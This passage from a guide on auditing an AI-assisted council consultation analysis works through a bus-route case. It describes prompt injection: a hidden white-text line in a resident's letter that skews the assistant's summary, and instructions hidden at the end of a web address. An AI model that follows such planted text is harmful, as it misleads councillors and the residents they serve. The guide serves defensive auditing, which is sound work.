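3. Remove the suspect document and run the task five more times.
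4. Count how often the conclusion appears in each set.

A single run of each kind would not be enough, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Many systems have a temperature setting that controls how random the choice of words is. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that a model's output can still vary at a temperature of zero, but only when two options are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small differences between runs have little effect when a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, but a considerable effect when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. The test is therefore least reliable when no option is clearly more likely than the others.

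Suppose the conclusion appears in 60 per cent of runs whether or not the document is there. One run with the document and one without would disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the officer might blame a harmless letter. With five runs of each kind, it is convincing if the conclusion appears in all five runs with the document and in none without it. If the document had no effect, five appearances across the ten runs would all fall in the first set only once in 252 times. At least four of the five would fall there about 10 per cent of the time.

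Choosing the conclusion in advance also helps. *MaxShapley* (2025) reports that when a model judged whole regenerated answers, it could give different scores to answers with much the same meaning.

The second weakness is that several documents may contain the same fault. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions about long documents in which the necessary fact appeared more than once. They covered one copy of the fact, then every copy they had found. Of the 32 questions GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly, it still answered 30 correctly with one copy covered, but only 17 with all known copies covered. A tester who covered only one copy would have wrongly concluded that 13 of the 32 answers (41 per cent) did not depend on the fact. For the other three models, the share was between 46 and 56 per cent. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions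 per model), but the differences were large.

Documents of the kind a council uses often repeat facts. Yuan and colleagues found an extra copy of a necessary fact for about one question in five overall, and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. The council's old figure of 11 passengers per bus might also appear in the transport plan and in letters that quote it, in which case removing only the ridership report would leave the error in place. The officer should search all the files for the figure and remove every copy together, or add a correction where the figure is in a resident's letter.

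If removing a document changes the summary, that doesn't make the document suspect or prove that a particular claim came from it. For example, removing the only letter about a missing kerb ramp would change the summary even if nothing were wrong with the letter. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested removal as a way to tell where claims came from. Across six models, the method scored only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

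The test is best for a document that is already suspicious for another reason, because testing 4,000 responses one at a time, with five runs each, would take 20,000 runs. To check for missing input, the officer can reverse the test by adding a few new interviews and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

### How the checks interfere with one another

Quarantine can make a sample less representative. Suppose 150 of the council's 480 older respondents and 50 younger respondents uploaded scanned letters, and the screen flagged them all because of the invisible text that scanning software adds. If the council left those responses out, older people's share would fall from 12 to 8.7 per cent, and their representation ratio from 0.4 to 0.29. Weighting could restore older people's share, but if people who write by hand have different views, it could not restore those views.

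These numbers are invented, and the problem is inferred rather than measured. The closest evidence is the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues, in which flag rates differed slightly between groups of applicants. The study did not measure how removing the flagged files affected the mix of applicants.

A council can test for the problem by comparing flag rates between groups. The Incubator for AI made a similar comparison to check whether Consult's list of themes suited disabled people less well. Reviewers found no fitting theme for 4.41 per cent of responses from people with a disability or health condition, 4.39 per cent from people without one, and 5.80 per cent from those who preferred not to say.

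The council can quarantine the text and still count the person who sent it. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of software developers' survey answers, left flagged responses out of the totals but kept them as context for the same person's other answers. The opposite is better for a consultation. If the form has a box for supporting or opposing the cut, the council can count that choice while the attached letter waits for review.

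Removing duplicate responses can hide how many people hold a view. Suppose 600 of the council's respondents sent the same campaign letter against the cut. If software kept only one copy, recorded opposition would fall from 1,792 of 4,000 (44.8 per cent) to 1,193 of 3,401 (35.1 per cent). Counting letters and arguments separately avoids this, and The Consultation Institute advises organisations to explain the method in the report. Staff should also screen the letters before grouping them, because one copy might contain a planted instruction and another might end with a sentence about the sender's own hospital visits.

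Updating data can also leave people out. For the old ridership report, staff counted everyone on the bus. If the newer ticket data excluded free passes, replacing the report with it would remove many older riders from the passenger figures. Ouyang and colleagues measured this kind of conflict. Their penalty on older documents also removed many current ones.

### What human reviewers catch

The procedure relies on people to read flagged files and question the summary, but the evidence suggests they often miss faults they have no reason to expect. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) describes a test in which 15 people reviewed introductory files for software projects and marked sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None identified the instructions planted in the files as suspicious. Nobody had told them to look for an attack, but office staff reading an ordinary attachment get no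 such warning either.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their earlier results, in 18 of 35 in the second. When they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a file is sound.

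Time was a better sign, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An obvious failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, but an organisation could still try placing a few harmless test files among the real ones to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch.

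An organisation would want to know whether reviewers notice an outdated passenger count or a missing group of riders. Neither study tested this, and evidence on it seems to be lacking, so the two studies can only serve as substitutes.

Seeing an AI system's answer first may also influence reviewers. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool's labels with those of human analysts. The F1 score for agreement was 0.75 when the analysts worked separately and 0.93 when they corrected labels the tool had already assigned. The analysts may have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves, though the two tests also used different consultation questions. It would be sensible for the council's officer to label a sample of responses before looking at the assistant's labels.

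### What it costs

Most published costs for consultation tools cover analysing responses, not checking inputs. According to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025), Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The median time per response in the disability benefits evaluation was 19 seconds. At that rate, the experts would have checked about 4,200 responses in 22 hours, so they probably checked only a sample. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of manual analysis at up to £100,000 per consultation. The Department for Transport estimates that its own tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

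None of these figures is the price of a complete set of input checks, so an organisation has to estimate its own. The software is cheap, since rules and a language model could screen the council's 4,000 responses for about 40 cents. Staff time costs much more. A rough estimate for the bus route is:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Record the inputs | 2 |
| Read 65 flagged responses | 3 |
| Confirm three critical claims | 3 |
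| Collect paper forms on two mornings | 8 |
| Read the 180 responses that fit no theme | 7 |
| Trace 50 responses to the summary | 3 |
| Run the removal test | 2 |
| Total | 28 |

That is about four working days, which would be too much for an internal briefing but little compared with a contract that recently cost £180,000 a year.

### Logs and responsibility

The officer can see the consultation files but perhaps not the vendor's instructions, the search index or the assistant's memory. Neumann and Singh argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that audits usually examine the model or the finished application and miss these layers in between. Each party tends to see only its own part, so it is hard to tell which layer caused a problem. The council should therefore name one officer to keep the whole record, and its contract should require the vendor to supply the extracted text and logs.

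The log has to keep details that seem unimportant. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a link to an apparently trusted news site with instructions hidden at the end of the web address. The assistant receives the whole address, so a log that kept only the site's name would omit the hidden instructions.

British public bodies already have a format for records describing the algorithmic tools they use. Central government departments must publish these records, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to do so. One example is *Consult*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025. It names the team responsible and the model, and explains how civil servants review the results. Its section on risks covers bias, opaque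 reasoning, specialist language and legal concerns, but not planted instructions. Under representativeness, it mentions only that some respondents skip questions. These records describe a tool in general, so the council would need a separate record for each important decision.

### The bus route from start to finish

Three weeks before the vote, the officer lists the 4,000 responses, the ridership report and the transport plan, and defines the people affected as the 10,000 who used the route in the past year. The vendor supplies the extracted text but won't disclose its own instructions to the assistant. The officer records the refusal and switches off the assistant's memory and web search. A colleague has already drafted a summary from the unchecked files and sent it to two councillors.

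The screens flag 65 responses, and the officer reads them all. Most contain scanning errors, leftover watermarks or demands addressed to the committee, but one contains the white line. The officer removes it from the working copy, keeps the resident's visible comments and asks who else handled the file. People aged over 65 sent 24 of the flagged responses, which is 5 per cent of all responses from their age group, compared with 1.2 per cent for everyone else. The officer returns every response to the count, so this difference does not leave older people underrepresented.

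The officer checks the dates next. The bus company supplies recent ticket data that includes free passes and shows 192 passengers a day. The officer replaces the old passenger count with this figure, the old cost with the one in the April 2026 contract and the old transport plan with the current one. Another bus still stops within 400 metres, but the current timetable shows it no longer runs before 8 am.

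The new data also shows that 40 per cent of riders are over 65, which raises weighted opposition to the cut to 56 per cent. The fifth of riders who have no internet access are still missing, so the officer takes paper forms onto the first bus on two mornings. Sixty of these riders reply, and 48 oppose the cut. They are not a random sample, so the officer doesn't add them to the percentage. The officer calculates that opposition among all riders would fall below half only if fewer than 26 per cent of riders without internet access opposed the cut (0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 26 = 50). That seems unlikely given the replies, although the calculation assumes that the weighted online figure is right. Several people also point out that passengers can book the replacement taxi only through an app, which no online response mentions.

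The officer then uses the removal test to check whether the white line affected the colleague's draft. All five summaries produced with the line in the files give most space to residents who could manage without the route, compared with one of the five produced after it was removed. If the line had no effect, a difference that large in this direction would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The officer withdraws the draft and tells both councillors why.

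The assistant writes a new summary from the checked files. Among the responses that fit no theme, the officer finds ten about the missing kerb ramp, visits the stop and confirms the problem. The final paper includes it, along with the number of people behind each opinion. Councillors vote for a three-month trial of a shorter timetable instead of a permanent cut. An auditor who opened the file a year later would see this record:

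| Entry | What the council recorded |
|---|---|
| Decision | Three-month trial, with the date of the vote and of the review |
| People affected | 10,000 people who used the route in the past year |
| Inputs | 4,000 online responses, 60 paper forms, ticket data, contract, timetable and current transport plan, with sources, dates and original files |
| System | Product, model version, settings, extracted text and every output; vendor's instructions not disclosed |
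| Planted text | 65 responses flagged, 64 returned unchanged and one returned without its hidden line; flag rates of 5% for over-65s and 1.2% for others |
| Dates | Period covered by the ticket data, start of the contract, and the day the officer checked the timetable |
| Missing people | Ratio of 0.3 for over-65s; 56% opposed after weighting; 48 of 60 riders without internet access opposed |
| Missing viewpoints | Taxi booking added from the paper forms, kerb ramp added from the responses that fitted no theme |
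| Removal test | Emphasis present in five of five runs with the white line and one of five without; first draft withdrawn |
| Remaining gaps | People who would use the bus but cannot; possible differences between online respondents and other riders of the same age |
| Responsibility | Names of the officer who made the checks, the second officer who reviewed them and the councillors who voted |
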